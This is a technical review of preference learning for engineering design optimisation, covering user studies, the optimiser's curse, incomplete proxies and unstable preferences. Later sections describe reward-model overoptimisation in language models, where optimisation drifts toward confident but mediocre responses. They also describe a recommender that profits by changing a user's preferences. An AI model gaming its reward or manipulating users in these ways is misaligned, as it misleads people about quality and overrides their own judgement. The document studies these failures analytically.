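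One participant said in an interview that they had wanted to reduce a particular setting but had to wait for the optimiser to propose it. Another wished they could "just tell the AI I don't like it". When a new proposal was worse than the last, some participants thought the optimiser was broken, although it has to try designs whose performance is uncertain to learn about them. Chan and colleagues suggest telling users whether a trial is meant to explore or to refine.

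A system that learns from comparisons would at least let users reject a design, which might give them back some control. In the study by Niwa and colleagues described earlier, people felt more in control when they could type requests to the optimiser. An engineer who has to defend the final design may need to do more than react to proposals. Two of Chan and colleagues' participants said they did not feel responsible for their final designs.

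### Experienced users are harder to satisfy

Novices may be more willing than experienced engineers to let an optimiser lead. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) compared people with different levels of experience in an experiment also covered in Ou's thesis. It analysed results from 60 people recruited online, 20 each for news summaries, photo colours and simplified 3D models. In each round, participants ranked four designs, with ties and "I don't know" allowed. From the fifth round, they could stop when satisfied.

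The researchers divided the people in each task into three groups, based on their self-rated skill, work experience and how recently they had done similar work. The more experienced people were less satisfied with the results (p = 0.001), and this effect did not differ significantly between the tasks. They also went through more rounds than novices when editing photos (p = 0.008), but not in the other two tasks. The data therefore don't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that people with more expertise needed more rounds in general.

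Ou and colleagues think that experienced people notice more flaws and keep looking for something better, whereas novices stop at a good enough result. They suggest treating an experienced user's dissatisfaction as a sign that the system needs improvement. In engineering, this dissatisfaction could mean that no combination of the design variables produces what the engineer has in mind. Asking the engineer more questions wouldn't help in that case, but adding a design variable might.

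"Experienced" is relative here. Nobody in the photo or 3D tasks called themselves an expert, and 80% of the people in the 3D task rated themselves as novices or as having no skill. The groups were also small, with six or seven people per task.

Ou and colleagues conclude that novices achieved the same quality as experts. Only one of their 15 measures of the results differed significantly between novices and experienced people (p = 0.046), and one such difference in 15 could easily be due to chance. But a comparison between groups of six or seven people can miss real differences. For photos, the measures cover only how far properties such as brightness and saturation moved from the original, so two edits can score the same even if one looks much better.

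### Small numbers and a missing comparison

Eleven people made the choices in the robot study, the controller study and the two Atalante studies. These studies are enough to show that the loop can work. Within 30 trials, people's choices guided four settings of a real robot, or six settings of an exoskeleton, to results they mostly liked.

Eleven people are too few to show how often the loop fails. If the exoskeleton user who rejected the learned gait three times out of four counts as a failure, the method failed for one of the six users in that study, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. More sessions with the same expert would not narrow this range much, because they would mainly show how well the method works for that person.

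None of these four studies compared the loop with a person who tuned the same settings by hand for the same number of trials. Chan and colleagues had a group that worked by hand, but their optimiser didn't learn preferences. The food extruder trial described earlier came closer, but its operators made at most four attempts each by hand, compared with 30 rounds using the system.

A direct test could ask 20 engineers to tune the same machine twice, once by hand and once with the system, in random order and with 30 trials each time. Each engineer would then compare their two results without knowing which was which. If 15 of the 20 preferred the system's result, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If there were no difference between the methods, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time.

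## How optimising a learned utility goes wrong

A utility function fitted to a few dozen answers is at least slightly wrong about most designs. An optimiser looks for the design with the highest learned utility, so it tends to find one whose utility the model overestimates. The errors would matter little if the engineer picked designs at random, because the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. In the worst case, called *overoptimisation*, the true utility falls while the optimiser keeps raising the learned utility. The causes covered here are random errors in the estimates, attributes missing from the model, and questions chosen using a model of the wrong form. More answers reliably reduce only the random errors.

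### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a system has estimated the utilities of 100 designs. The true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance, so the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 such estimates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5. True utility and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average half of this top score is error and the design's true utility is only about 1.8.

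Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so an engineer who chose design 37 in advance would find its estimate right on average. The bias comes from choosing a design after seeing the estimates.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, gives a short proof. Let k be the design with the highest estimate and m the design that is truly best. Design k's estimate is at least as high as m's and its true utility is no higher, so its estimate exceeds its true utility by at least as much as m's does. For m, this excess averages zero, because the errors don't affect which design is truly best. For k, it therefore averages zero or more, and exactly zero only if the engineer always picks the best design.

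| Designs compared | Average top estimate | Average true utility of that design |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Comparing more designs increases the disappointment but also leads to a better design. Choosing the design with the highest estimate is still the best decision the engineer can make with these estimates, even though that estimate is a poor forecast. The curse does not cause overoptimisation when all the errors are equally large.

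An overestimate can still mislead the system about which design the user will prefer. Suppose the current bracket has a known utility of 1.5, and the user's noise is √2 σ = 1, as in earlier examples. If the system trusts an estimate of 3.5 for a new bracket, it expects the user to prefer that bracket 98% of the time, when the user would actually prefer it about 58% of the time.

The optimiser's curse is strongest when the options are close in true value. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's estimated value exceeded its true value by 0.85 on average. This average fell to 0.54 when neighbouring options were 1 apart, and to 0.07 when they were 3 apart. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error,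 which they corrected in 2007.

### Why a correct Bayesian estimate removes the bias

A Bayesian estimate combines a design's raw estimate with information about designs in general. In the example with 100 designs, it is half the raw estimate, so the top score falls to 1.8, which matches the average true utility of the chosen design. They match because a correct Bayesian estimate is, by definition, the average true utility given all the data. The system chooses a design using only those data, so the choice adds no bias.

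Halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, so the engineer picks the same design but has a more realistic expectation of it. The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the true utilities have variance 1, as before, and the engineer's estimates have an error standard deviation of 0.2 for ten familiar brackets and 3 for 100 unfamiliar ones.

| Rule for choosing | Average score of the winner | Average true utility |
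|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate, familiar brackets only | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Highest raw estimate, all 110 brackets | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Highest Bayesian estimate, all 110 brackets | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the unfamiliar brackets raises the winning raw score from 1.6 to 7.9 and nearly halves the winner's true utility, so here the curse does cause overoptimisation. The Bayesian estimate keeps 96% of a familiar bracket's raw score but only 10% of an unfamiliar one's, so an unfamiliar bracket rarely wins. A Gaussian process makes a similar correction, because its estimates stay close to the starting value for designs far from any test.

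### When the assumptions behind the estimate are wrong

The Bayesian correction works only if the system's assumptions are right. Suppose it assumes that the true utilities of the 100 designs have variance 4 instead of 1. It then keeps 80% of each raw estimate instead of half, and expects 2.8 from a design that delivers 1.8. If it assumes a variance of 0.25, it expects only 0.7 from the same design. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that overestimating the variance is the more common mistake, because people who know little about the options tend to assume too wide a range. It describes a remedy from Smith and Winkler, a *hierarchical* model in which the estimates help determine the value the model pulls them towards.

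A wrong kernel can do more damage than a wrong variance because it can change which designs the system tries. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) reports simulations of a standard search that used measured values rather than a user's comparisons. With the wrong prior, the search sometimes gave inaccurate uncertainty ranges and missed the best point.

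A second set of data can reveal random errors. If the system chooses a design using one set of estimates and predicts its utility from an independent, unbiased set, the prediction is right on average. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), which applies Bayesian optimisation to clinical trials, similarly recommends returning the tested setting with the best model estimate, instead of the one with the best observed result, and then evaluating it again.

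An independent data set does not help if the second model shares the first one's bias. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported how much a data-driven policy would improve decisions, and 53 of them had used a predictive model to estimate the improvement. They then simulated the matching of refugees to cities so that no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment. A standard evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%.

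Bastani and colleagues prove that such false gains can occur even when the model is accurate on held-back data and the evaluation uses a separate sample. One cause is regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where there are few data. A similar error is likely in a design loop. If an engineer never tests very thin brackets because they are obviously bad, a Gaussian process would predict roughly average utility for them, which is far too high. A second model fitted to new answers about the same sensible brackets would have the same error.

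Policy makers often can't observe what would have happened to a refugee in another city, but engineers can usually simulate or build the chosen bracket and ask the user about it. This would catch an error in the learned utility of thin brackets, provided the user can see the fault or it appears in the test results.

### Attributes missing from the learned utility

Some faults are not visible in either place. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed what happens when an optimiser's proxy leaves out something the user values. They assume that:

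- the user's utility increases with every attribute;
- all the attributes draw on a shared budget, and each has a lower limit;
- the proxy increases with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one;
- the optimiser can choose any combination within the budget, and keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower limit. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. They note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". If the user cares little about the omitted attribute, it may be right to give it up.

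A second theorem shows that optimising an incomplete proxy can bring the true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, always leads to states that are either impossible or bad for the user. Second, the lower limit of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. Such losses typically occur when each attribute matters less the more of it the user already has.

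For example, a bracket might be scored on lightness, stiffness, looks and fatigue life (the number of load cycles it survives before cracking). The scores can add up to at most 0, so at that limit, raising one score means lowering another. The user wants to minimise the sum of e^−s over all four scores s, so losing a point matters more when the score is already low. The learned objective has the right form for the first three scores but omits fatigue life, because the user has only ever judged mass, deflection and looks. The optimiser therefore takes points from fatigue life and shares them equally among the other three.

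| Fatigue score | Each other score | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 4.19 | 4.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 4.87 |
| −2 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 8.93 |
| −3 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 21.19 |

The learned cost falls at every step. The true cost falls at first, because the original bracket lasted longer than it needed to, but then rises steeply. If −3 is the lowest possible fatigue score, the optimiser stops when it reaches that score. In a real bracket, the optimiser might shrink the rounded inside corners, which add a little mass and little stiffness but help prevent cracks.

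### Where the assumptions fail in engineering

The assumption that the optimiser can choose any combination of attributes within the budget often fails for real brackets, because the optimiser can change only the design variables, and there may be few of them. If the corner radius is fixed, the optimiser can't reduce it to improve another attribute. Some attributes also improve together. A thicker plate bends less and usually has lower stress, so a preference for low deflection gives fatigue life some protection even though nobody asked the user about it.

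Constraints change the lower limits. If the engineer requires the bracket to survive at least a million cycles, the theorem still applies, and the optimiser may well return a bracket that lasts exactly a million cycles. That is harmless if a million cycles is enough.

The search may also stop early. In the table, an engineer who stopped when the fatigue score reached 0 would have had the best bracket. But limiting the search to 30 trials doesn't guarantee an early stop, because between trials the program can check the learned utility of thousands of untested designs with little computation and propose the most extreme one.

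Finally, utility doesn't always increase with an attribute. Measuring closeness to a target, as described earlier, avoids this problem, but two such attributes may then improve together instead of trading off within a budget.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies

One remedy is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy correctly describes the user's utility for the remaining attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many attributes and some are unknown. For example, a program can't preserve fatigue life without some way of calculating it.

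Another remedy is to let the user change the proxy at regular intervals. The proxy should contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility the user gains per unit of budget spent on an attribute. A small enough improvement in the proxy then also improves the true utility, as long as the optimiser reduces omitted attributes only to improve those in the proxy. Without that condition, it could greatly reduce fatigue life for almost no gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch the optimiser off immediately.

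In the first row of the table, fatigue life has a sensitivity of e^−1, or 0.37, and the other three each have a sensitivity of 1.40. Leaving out fatigue life is therefore safe at first, but the guarantee ends when the fatigue score reaches 0, where all four sensitivities equal 1. The true cost is also lowest at that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, the optimiser may trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, while the others stay fixed. If the user's utility and the budget are suitably smooth and curved, this process reaches the best possible state.

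These remedies require someone to know how much each attribute matters at the current design, including attributes left out of the model. For example, an engineer could run a slow fatigue analysis every ten rounds and add fatigue life to the model when it starts to matter. Asking the user for more comparisons would not show when that happens, because fatigue life doesn't appear on the screen.

### Questions chosen by the wrong model

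A model can include every relevant attribute and still be wrong about how the user's rating depends on them. Suppose a user rates plates between 2 and 10 mm thick. Their rating rises steadily from 0 at 2 mm to 8 at 4 mm, then stays at 8 for thicker plates. The system wrongly assumes that the rating changes at a constant rate over the whole range. Ratings at the two ends would then give the most precise estimate of the slope, so the system asks only about 2 mm and 10 mm. It fits a straight line from 0 to 8 and predicts a rating of 2 for the 4 mm plate, which the user would rate 8.

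A straight line fitted to answers at many random thicknesses would have a typical error of 1.5 points over the range, compared with 3.5 for the line from the two ends. If the ratings had followed a straight line, asking about the ends would have been the better strategy.

*Active learning bias* is the loss of accuracy that results when a system's choice of questions gives it an unrepresentative set of answers. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* by simulating people who chose between accepting a gamble and getting nothing. Each gamble won the person one amount of money with some probability and otherwise lost them another. There were 200 possible gambles, and each session had 100 questions. The system picked either the question with the highest expected information or one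 at random.

The system assumed *expected utility theory*, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its true probability. When the simulated people followed this theory, adaptive and random questions both eventually led to predictions about as good as possible, and adaptive questions did so faster. Sloman and colleagues then simulated people who followed *cumulative prospect theory*, which describes real choices better and allows for distorted probabilities, with parameters that no version of the system's model could match. Over 1,000 simulations, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The bias was generally larger when the model fitted the people less well.

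The bias became smaller when the system assumed that people's choices were noisier than they really were. Sloman and colleagues looked for the reason in a simpler test, fitting a straight-line model to measurements from a curve. Multiplying the assumed standard deviation of the noise by ten removed the bias. When they kept the questions the low-noise model had chosen and raised the assumed noise only in the analysis, the bias shrank almost as much. The improvement therefore came mainly from less confident predictions, with little from better questions.

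Assuming more noise makes the model's predictions less confident, so they score better when the model is wrong. But it doesn't give the model the right shape, so the design with the highest estimated utility may still be a bad choice. Each answer also changes the model less, so the user has to answer more questions. Sloman and colleagues also suggest testing whether the model fits, adding some exploratory questions, and using a more flexible model such as a Gaussian process.

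Their results probably overstate the problem for some design searches. They scored predictions over all 200 gambles equally, but a design search mainly needs accurate predictions near the best design. A rule such as EUBO selects mostly promising designs to ask about, so the model can become accurate there even if it is poor elsewhere. However, a wrong model may identify the wrong designs as promising. If the user's rating peaked at 4 mm and fell slightly towards 10 mm, a straight line through the two ends would still slope upwards, and the search would stay at 10 mm.

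### Reward models for language models

A reward model trained on people's choices between responses is also a learned utility. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens when such a model is optimised too far. They used a large, fixed reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" score at any time. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised against the smaller models. The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the fixed model rose at first and then fell.

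Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, treat overoptimisation as a well-studied problem and link it to responses that differ from those in the training data, where the reward model is unreliable. Their method adds a learned reference score to training, and they interpret this score as a penalty for uncertainty.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a mathematical account of one way the reward can mislead. A common training method raises the average reward but penalises moving away from the original language model. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal result multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Gans supposes that

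r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the response's true quality, s is a spurious feature such as a confident tone, and α is between 0 and 1. The spurious feature then multiplies the probability by e^((1 − α)s/λ), a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the original model gives three kinds of response. Poor responses (q = 0.1, s = 0) and good ones (q = 0.8, s = 0) each make up 49.5%. The remaining 1% are confident but mediocre (q = 0.3, s = 1). The confident but mediocre responses get a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the good ones.

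| Penalty λ | Share of confident, mediocre responses | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Moderate optimisation mostly replaces poor responses with good ones. Stronger optimisation then replaces the good responses with the confident, mediocre ones, which had been too rare to matter. The average reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Gao and colleagues observed the same pattern, though the numbers here are made up.

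Quality need not fall under Gans's proposition. Rewarding confidence would help if confident responses were usually correct. He is most concerned about cases where confidence and quality are correlated in the training data but not when people use the model. He suggests either a stronger penalty or keeping the original model general and applying preferences when choosing among its responses. The two-model method for measured outcomes also keeps preferences separate.

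### What carries over to a design loop

A design optimiser that returns the design with the highest learned utility is like a language model trained with λ close to zero. Nothing keeps it near familiar designs unless someone adds a rule to do so, and a later section describes such rules. A tiny region of the design space can therefore determine the result, just as 1% of the responses did.

The number of such regions grows with the number of design variables. As a rough guide, suppose each variable's range contains ten regions whose utilities are nearly unrelated. With the same variances as in the example of 100 designs, the winning raw estimate would be too high by about 1.1 with one variable, 1.8 with two and 2.7 with four. A language model can produce far more kinds of response, so its optimiser has many more chances to find an error.

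Reward models for language models typically learn from thousands of comparisons, but a design loop may have only 30. With so few, the learned utility far from the tested designs depends mostly on the assumed kernel and starting estimate. Wrong assumptions are therefore likely to be a bigger problem for design loops than for language models.

The user's continued involvement is a design loop's main protection. If the optimiser proposes a bracket that the model overrates, the user rejects it in the next round, and the model lowers its estimates for similar brackets. This protection disappears when the system stops asking the user, as in the block-pushing study, where the researchers froze the learned cost and optimised it without the expert. A design loop run this way most closely resembles the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Engineers still can't use their measurements to decide when to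 stop, because they measured optimisation by how far a distribution over text had moved, and a search that returns a single bracket has no equivalent distance.

The user's rejections don't protect against faults the user can't see. A person comparing two responses may miss a false statement, just as a person comparing two brackets may miss a short fatigue life. But an engineer who thinks to check fatigue life can calculate it for the chosen bracket before anyone builds it. There is no equally dependable way to calculate whether a response is true.

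## Preferences that change, conflict or do not yet exist

The previous section described failures as gaps between a learned utility and the user's true one. This assumes that the user has one utility function, and that it stays the same from the first question to the last. Suppose an engineer says that bracket A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No utility function can give these answers, because A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

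A standard preference model gives no warning when an engineer's answers form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The three utility differences around the cycle add up to zero, so making one answer more likely makes at least one of the others less likely. If A's utility is 1 higher than B's and C's is halfway between, the logistic formula gives the three answers a joint probability of 0.73 × 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.10. Equal utilities give 0.5³ = 0.125, the highest possible value, so the model fits equal utilities and treats each answer as a coin toss. If the engineer repeats the cycle ten times, the best fit stays the same, although 30 coin tosses would match all 30 answers only about once in a billion attempts.

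Ou and colleagues point out that preferential Bayesian optimisation assumes a fixed choice function, although people may change their objective during a search. Researchers often treat a reversed choice as noise without asking why the person made it. A model that learns each pair's result separately, such as the one González and colleagues proposed, can reproduce a cycle in which a person prefers bracket A to B, B to C, and C to A. It still can't identify a best bracket, because none is preferred to both of the others.

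### Four explanations for a cycle

The engineer may have made a mistake. If someone with a firm ranking gets one comparison in ten wrong, comparing three brackets in pairs will produce a cycle 9% of the time, against 25% for someone who answers at random. One cycle is therefore only weak evidence that the engineer lacks a firm ranking.

The engineer may also be using a criterion that the model leaves out. This can produce a cycle only if the criterion affects some comparisons and not others, because someone who also considers looks in every comparison can still rank all three brackets. Suppose the engineer takes the lighter bracket unless the masses differ by less than 0.3 kg, in which case they take the one that bends less. A is 0.4 kg lighter than B, so A wins. B and C differ by only 0.2 kg, so B wins on deflection, and C beats A in the same way. This sensible rule produces the cycle above.

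A change of mind can have the same effect if the engineer answered the three questions at different times. The engineer may also have no settled preference, and may have picked a bracket only because the program offered no "I don't know" button. Extra questions can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Same three questions again | Brackets swapped, or shown after other designs | Time stamps |
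|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually a consistent ranking | Little effect | No pattern |
| Criterion used for some pairs only | The same cycle | Little effect | No pattern |
| Change of mind | A ranking that fits the recent answers | Little effect | Early and late answers conflict |
| No settled preference | Answers vary | Answers may follow the order or context | No lasting pattern |

Suppose the program asks about each of the three pairs five times. An engineer who has a firm preference in each pair, but answers wrongly one time in ten, would give at least four matching answers on all three pairs 78% of the time, compared with 5% for an engineer who answers at random. But this takes 15 questions, half of a typical 30-answer session, and people may repeat an answer because they remember it. Repeating questions is worthwhile mainly for pairs where the answer could decide the final design.

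Recording when a user gave each answer takes no extra effort, and it lets a method give older answers less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which trains language models on comparisons collected over a period, adds time to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the chance of preferring one response depends on the rewards at that moment. It assumes a limit on how far the rewards can drift, and a parameter γ controls how much the method discounts old answers. With γ = 0.9 per round, an answer from 20 rounds ago has 12% of the weight of a new one. This reduces the effective amount of data, since 30 answers, one per round, count for only about ten new ones. Gradual discounting also suits slow drift better than a sudden change, such as a new weight limit from a client.

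Many recent methods still assume that a user's preferences stay fixed. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) presents a method that learns how a user weighs several objectives, and lists its fixed preference vector as a limitation.

### Preferences constructed while answering

Psychologists have a more radical explanation for unstable answers. Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct preferences while answering questions, so the questions do more than reveal them. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson also found that the task and its context shape what people say they prefer.

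The form of a question can matter as much as its content. Ou and colleagues treat this as an interface design problem, and Pommeranz and colleagues review some of the psychology behind it. In three studies, Fischer and others found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one value until two options match. Suppose an engineer who cares most about mass chooses A over B. Under the weighted cost, this choice implies a weight on mass above 2/3. The program then asks how far A could bend and still be as good as B, and the engineer says 1.6 mm, which implies a weight of 0.5. No single weight fits both answers, and neither answer is obviously mistaken.

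Answering a question about preferences can also change later answers. Pommeranz and colleagues cite experiments by Simon and others in which people came to place more value on the attributes of the option they were choosing and less on those of the option they were rejecting. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from later research that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, as an engineer's are at the start of an unfamiliar design problem.

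### The effect of the starting point

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand before sentencing. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months, a difference of roughly a third of the gap between the demands. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Similar effects occur when people state their own preferences rather than judge someone else.

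Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested 320 people on a standard way of drawing a value curve. If the method were used for deflection, the user would choose a midpoint so that improving from 2.0 mm to the midpoint is worth as much as improving from the midpoint to 1.2 mm. An analyst first suggests a starting value. They found that this starting value could change the curve and therefore the overall value of the options.

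In a made-up case, an analyst suggests a starting value of 1.3 mm to one engineer, who settles on a midpoint of 1.4 mm, and 1.8 mm to another, who settles on 1.7 mm. If mass and deflection count equally and mass is scored linearly, designs A and B both score 0.50 with either midpoint. C scores 0.46 with the first engineer's midpoint and 0.60 with the second's, so the analyst's suggestion determines whether C ranks last or first.

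Leaving out the starting value reduced the bias in the experiment, as did adding a second value on the other side. Sun and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect if the second value is implausible, and that adding one to every question is tiring.

The preferences people express in interactive optimisation can also depend on the starting point. Buchanan and Corner (1997), in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, gave people a problem with three objectives. The starting point anchored those who used the Zionts–Wallenius method, which narrows the weights through the user's answers. The effect was not significant when people searched freely, although that doesn't show it was absent. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, found different degrees of anchoring in two weighting methods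 with different starting points.

A design loop usually starts with a few random designs, so the anchor is random. Many acquisition functions then keep the current favourite on the screen, which could strengthen the anchoring effect, though none of these experiments tested that.

### The case for stable preferences

In the 1990s, the economist Charles Plott challenged the constructive view, proposing that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. On this view, odd answers come mostly from inexperience. Engineers have an advantage because they can test a part, such as a bracket, and learn from how it performs.

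Kanwal and Tran defend the constructive view, but some of the research they review only partly supports it. People often keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, and their broad values are fairly persistent. An engineer may firmly want a bracket that won't fail but have no fixed trade-off between grams and millimetres.

Stable answers don't show that users had a preference before they were asked, because repeated questions can create a stable preference as well as reveal one. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people persist with a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. Engineers may likewise keep choosing light brackets because they have defended them for 20 rounds.

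An engineer might start by insisting on 1.0 kg, see that such a bracket bends by 2.0 mm, and end up choosing C at 1.2 kg. This change has at least three possible explanations. The engineer may have learned a fact, for example that 2.0 mm of bending makes a cable rub. In that case, the engineer's utility for a working machine is unchanged, and the early answers rested on a wrong belief. The engineer may instead have set a target before knowing what was achievable, and then moved it. Or the engineer may have had no exchange rate between mass and bending until the search required one.

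On either reading, the later answers are probably the better guide. If the engineer was discovering a stable preference, a different sequence of designs should have led to the same bracket. But if the engineer was constructing a preference, a session that opened with stiff, heavy brackets might have ended at B, and the engineer might have been just as satisfied.

### Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

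*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the more hopeful case, in which a person has stable preferences but is still discovering them. In its setup, a learner repeatedly picks an option and experiences its reward, and a predictor has to infer the rewards from the picks alone.

Their weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that the average loss from not always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is the learner's most recent pick. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's own total loss.

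The predictor can't learn the rest of the rewards. If an engineer picks C every time, C may be far better than A and B, or all three may be equally good. The engineer has no regret in either case, so the predictor can't tell the two cases apart, however many choices it observes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only the best option may be of little use in practice, because people often want preferences that still apply in a new environment. If C's alloy became unavailable, the predictor would have no basis for choosing between A and B.

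Their stronger assumption is that the learner picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the learner's current estimate of that option's reward and β measures how consistently the learner picks the better option. The learner's estimates must also converge on the true rewards. The predictor counts how often the learner has picked each option and takes the logarithms of these counts. It recovers all the rewards, apart from an arbitrary zero point, and its average error shrinks as the picks accumulate. It requires the value of β, and the learner must have picked every option at least once.

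Early mistakes can affect the estimates for a long time. Suppose an engineer misjudges deflection and picks A in the first 20 rounds, but from then on picks A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. With β = 1, the estimates would typically be as follows.

| Picks so far | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Estimated lead of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 15% | 30% | −0.61 |
| 200 | 19% | 27% | 54% | 1.04 |
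| Very many | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.79 |

The predictor still ranks A first after 40 picks, which is more than most engineers would make. The theorems describe what happens over very long periods, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test them on people.

Unlike a predictor that only observes choices, a design loop can ask the engineer to compare A with B even when C is the clear favourite, so it can learn about options that a no-regret learner would stop picking. But it still assumes that the true rewards stay fixed while the engineer learns them. If the questions themselves help to create the preference, the estimates have no fixed target to approach.

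### When shifting the user pays

A system that can change what users like may score well by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions to include this influence. The reward function R_θ depends on the person's state of mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the outside world and θ. When a person's possible reward functions imply different best courses of action, someone has to decide which one counts.

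In their main example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy recommendation and scores it −100, but afterwards he likes them and scores each one 100. If a system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is positive from the third step onwards, even though Bob wanted none of this before he changed.

The same arithmetic could apply to brackets. Suppose an engineer likes stiff brackets, which are hard to design, so the program's proposals get an average rating of 6 out of 10. After three rounds of light brackets rated 4, the engineer comes to like them, and the program can find light brackets that rate a 9. In any session longer than five rounds, shifting the engineer's taste gives a higher total rating. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible reward functions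 and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the shift than without it, a system that maximises the sum of the person's ratings will cause the shift, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets the next click but loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

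### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Objections the user had earlier count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | It can lock in early views and leave the later user unhappy |
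| The one the user would have had without the system | It gives up on improving the user's judgement, and some influence can still pay |
| The user's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Doing nothing may be all that is allowed |
| The user's now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains |
| One judgement picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
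| Every judgement the user could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only option that none of them rejects |

Under the last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose, a course of action is acceptable only if it scores at least as high as not using the system under every reachable reward function. Suppose the engineer's weight on mass could be 0.5 or 0.8, and the current bracket weighs 1.5 kg and bends by 2.1 mm. A, B and C all score higher than this bracket at both weights, so the system may propose any of them. But if the current bracket is B, which is the best at 0.5, changing to A or C would be worse at that weight, so the system must keep B even if the engineer's weight ends up at 0.8.

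Kanwal and Tran reply that following this standard would often mean doing nothing. In their view, influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so it needs to be governed. They suggest maximising an estimate of the person's wellbeing within limits, such as a limit on how much conflict the system may create between short-term wants and longer-term values. Another limit requires that the person would still endorse what happened, judging by their final preferences. A system that had changed those preferences could pass this test, just as it could under the second objective in the table, so the proposal would have to rely mainly on its limits on manipulation to rule out such a system. The proposal is a mathematical sketch, and someone still has to measure the preferences and set the limits.

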